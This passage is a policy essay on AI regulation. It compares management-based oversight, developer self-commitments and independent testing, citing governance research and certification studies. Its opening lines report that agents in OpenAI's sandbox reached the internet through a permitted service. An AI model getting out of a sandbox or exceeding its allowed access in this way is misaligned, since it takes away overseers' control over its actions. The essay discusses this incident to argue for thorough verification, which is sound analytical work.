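
Even there, the specification has to cover the right boundary. A proof that no traffic could leave OpenAI's sandbox except through the permitted software service might have been correct, but the agents would still have reached the internet through that service. To be useful, the proof would have had to cover the service too.

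### Oversee how the company manages risk

People who would rely on internal governance make the opposite complaint, that fixed tests and rules cannot keep up. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguished three points at which a regulator can step in. The regulator can tell companies which technology to use, set the results they must achieve, or require them to plan how they will find and control their own risks. They argued that the last approach suits industries in which companies differ greatly and results are hard to measure.

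A cannery and a cheese maker, for example, face different hazards, and no inspector could write one set of rules for both. The regulator instead requires each factory to identify where contamination could occur, decide how to prevent it, keep records, and revise the plan when something changes.

Coglianese and Crum apply this to AI, which they consider even more varied. They compare fixed rules to guardrails beside a road and management requirements to a dog's leash, which gives the dog some freedom but requires a person to hold the other end. If a regulator bans any use of race in a model to prevent discrimination, the model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking whether it does. A company required to look for and reduce discrimination would have to deal with both problems.

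Under this approach, a developer would document what its system is for and how it could fail, set up procedures to reduce the risks, and keep checking whether the procedures work. Regulators could read the records, and outside auditors could examine the plans. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more harm or had already caused problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar position by asking what should make a developer subject to the law. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, almost certainly fell below that threshold but was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. It had learned to reason at length before answering, so its ability depended partly on how much computing it used after training.

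Counting the operations is also difficult, because developers restart failed training runs, try techniques that add nothing, and use one model to generate data for another. A law would have to specify which of these operations count. If it instead covered models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Regulators can track a company's spending more easily than the design of its models, and a start-up would know it was exempt. The law could cover everything risky the company does, including how it guards its secrets and uses models internally. An AI developer resembles a bank more than a drug company, since a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

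California's SB 53 already resembles this proposal, because its heaviest duties depend partly on a developer's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design and disclose their own risk management while allowing government bodies to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

These are strong arguments for making the developer's management the main subject of regulation, and their authors present them that way. Coglianese and Crum would allow a specific rule where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to direct a person who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. They also list adversarial testing among the practices a regulator could require. Ball and Ramakrishnan keep some role for rules about models and uses, and call their proposal exploratory. They concede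 that it may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this.

#### Evidence from other management systems

Internal governance would be enough by itself only if good management reliably led to good results and outsiders could tell good management from good paperwork. Other industries provide some evidence on both points.

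Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that regulating management can work, though they add that such results are "never guaranteed". Research found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Researchers could detect these improvements only because someone had measured the pollution and counted the illnesses, so the best evidence for regulating management also depends on measuring results.

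Voluntary certification has a more mixed record. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, with similar ones that had not. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

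The much better survival of certified companies is encouraging, because a meaningless certificate would probably not be associated with it. But companies chose whether to seek certification, and even careful matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek it. The large differences were also in business performance, which ISO 9001 is meant to help. The effect on safety was small, so a company that manages quality well may still not manage a particular danger well.

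Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management. Some certified facilities had carried out its requirements much more thoroughly than others, and they had better environmental performance afterwards. The management system apparently made a difference when people used it, but a customer could not tell from the certificate whether they did.

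*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) found that corrective actions after safety audits dealt largely with paperwork and other minor matters, and much less with serious hazards. Missing signatures are easy to find and fix, so an audit can lead to many completed actions while leaving a dangerous machine unchanged.

These studies cover factories and ordinary businesses, and a frontier developer might do better or worse. But they suggest that regulators should require good management without relying on it alone. Suppose two chatbot companies hold the same certificate and follow the same procedures equally carefully, but one's filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests and the other's stops 60 per cent. An auditor who looked only at their management would miss this difference, but a tester could find it in an afternoon with a few hundred requests.

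### Let companies keep their word

The boldest single-layer position is that a public promise is enough because the company has its own reasons to keep it. The US administration came closest to this position in September 2026 with the voluntary White House accord. Mascellino reports that President Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules and that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

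Several arguments besides trust in executives support this position. Six rivals publicly signed the same promises, and each has an interest in exposing a competitor that breaks them. Banks and hospitals can switch suppliers after a scandal. If a company carelessly causes harm, the victims can sue it, because American law already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. A company can also change a promise in a week, whereas Congress might need years to correct a badly written law.

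The accord itself calls for controls and audits, and the administration does not claim that written commitments can replace them. It is betting that companies will adopt both without a legal duty, so the policy layer has to be strong enough to produce the other two.

This would work only if outsiders found out about broken promises and the consequences cost the company more than it had saved. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping a safeguard, but would lose $400 million in sales and damages if the public found out. Keeping the promise pays only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5 per cent (50/400). Customers cannot see a developer's internal controls, so for many of those controls the chance may well be lower.

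Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, the victims can recover at most a tenth of it, so the company has too little financial reason to prevent the disasters that safety frameworks address. Competition can also favor either safety or speed, since a hospital may prefer the safer product while most customers prefer the one that arrives first. Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards partly because competitors might not hold back theirs.

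A more basic difficulty is that incentives affect only what people decide to do. Anthropic had every reason to run its biological filters on its contractors' conversations and believed it was doing so. A larger fine or a worse scandal might have led it to check sooner, but it needed an independent count of the traffic to find the gap.

Brent Mittelstadt made a related argument in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), when companies and governments were publishing lists of values such as fairness and transparency. Many of the lists resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work tolerably well in medicine because of conditions that were weaker or missing in AI development. Doctors share the aim of promoting a patient's health and owe duties to that patient. They can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history,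 they have proven methods for putting principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies can punish them. An AI engineer might owe loyalty mainly to an employer, and no professional body could end the engineer's career.

Mittelstadt's argument is weaker against the best current policies than it was against the 2019 lists of principles, which were vaguer. A promise of fairness can mean almost anything, but an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to give at least 200 employees the full text of a report. Developers have also built up methods for testing models and running release reviews, and three American states can now penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. However, policies have improved largely because companies and lawmakers added tests, controls and legal penalties, which supports Mittelstadt's view that principles were not enough on their own.

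The government does not seem to rely on promises in practice either. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is true, developers face something less predictable than a law, because they cannot know in advance what they have to show.

Some developers have asked for legislation. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and Khan (2026) examines it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Large companies may want a federal law for their own reasons, such as replacing several state laws with a single one. Still, they would have less to gain from a federal law if reputation and competition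 were enough to keep every developer careful.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering a stronger form of self-regulation, in which a self-regulatory organisation would set rules for AI. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and a company that objected could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Binding rules would solve the problem that companies' promises are optional, though critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

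ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says the government must approve any private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail. That seems the right condition. An industry body may well know more than a government agency about how to test a model, but its members would all benefit if it chose to test less rigorously.

### Where one layer may do

Coglianese and Crum suggest asking of any AI tool, "What's the worst that can happen because of the AI?" For software that recommends films, they answer that customers might cancel their subscriptions. The company can see within days whether people watch what the software recommends, and it can restore the previous version if they don't. Measuring results is probably all the assurance this software needs.

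Suppose a bad update costs the film service $20,000 in cancellations and happens twice a year. A formal release review that prevents half of these losses would save $20,000 a year. If the review costs $100,000 a year in staff time, the company should accept the losses instead.

A written rule can also be enough. A small firm might let its staff use a chatbot to draft notes of internal meetings, provided that whoever asks for the notes reads them before sending them. That person was at the meeting and will notice most mistakes, and a colleague who spots another can correct it by replying. Testing the chatbot on hundreds of sample meetings would be a waste of money.

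In other cases, a single control removes most of the risk. A firm that doesn't want staff to paste customers' records into a chatbot can block the chatbot on its computers, and then has little reason to study how the model behaves. Someone should still try to open the chatbot to check that the block works, but this takes a minute.

One layer is enough in these examples because failures do little harm, are easy to notice and can be reversed. A system has to meet all three conditions, and whether it does depends more on its use than on its technology. Social media platforms use recommendation software much like the film service's. Coglianese and Crum describe a 14-year-old girl in London who took her own life after months of seeing recommended material about suicide and self-harm. A coroner named social media as a contributing factor. A platform that measured only viewing time might have counted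 those months as a success.

Failures can also be hard to see when each one looks minor. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on past applications, which came overwhelmingly from men, and abandoned it after discovering that it favoured men as a result. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which could have many causes, and may have taken another job by the time anyone investigates. To find the pattern, the company has to decide that a difference between men and women would matter, record every recommendation, and compare the rates for the two groups.
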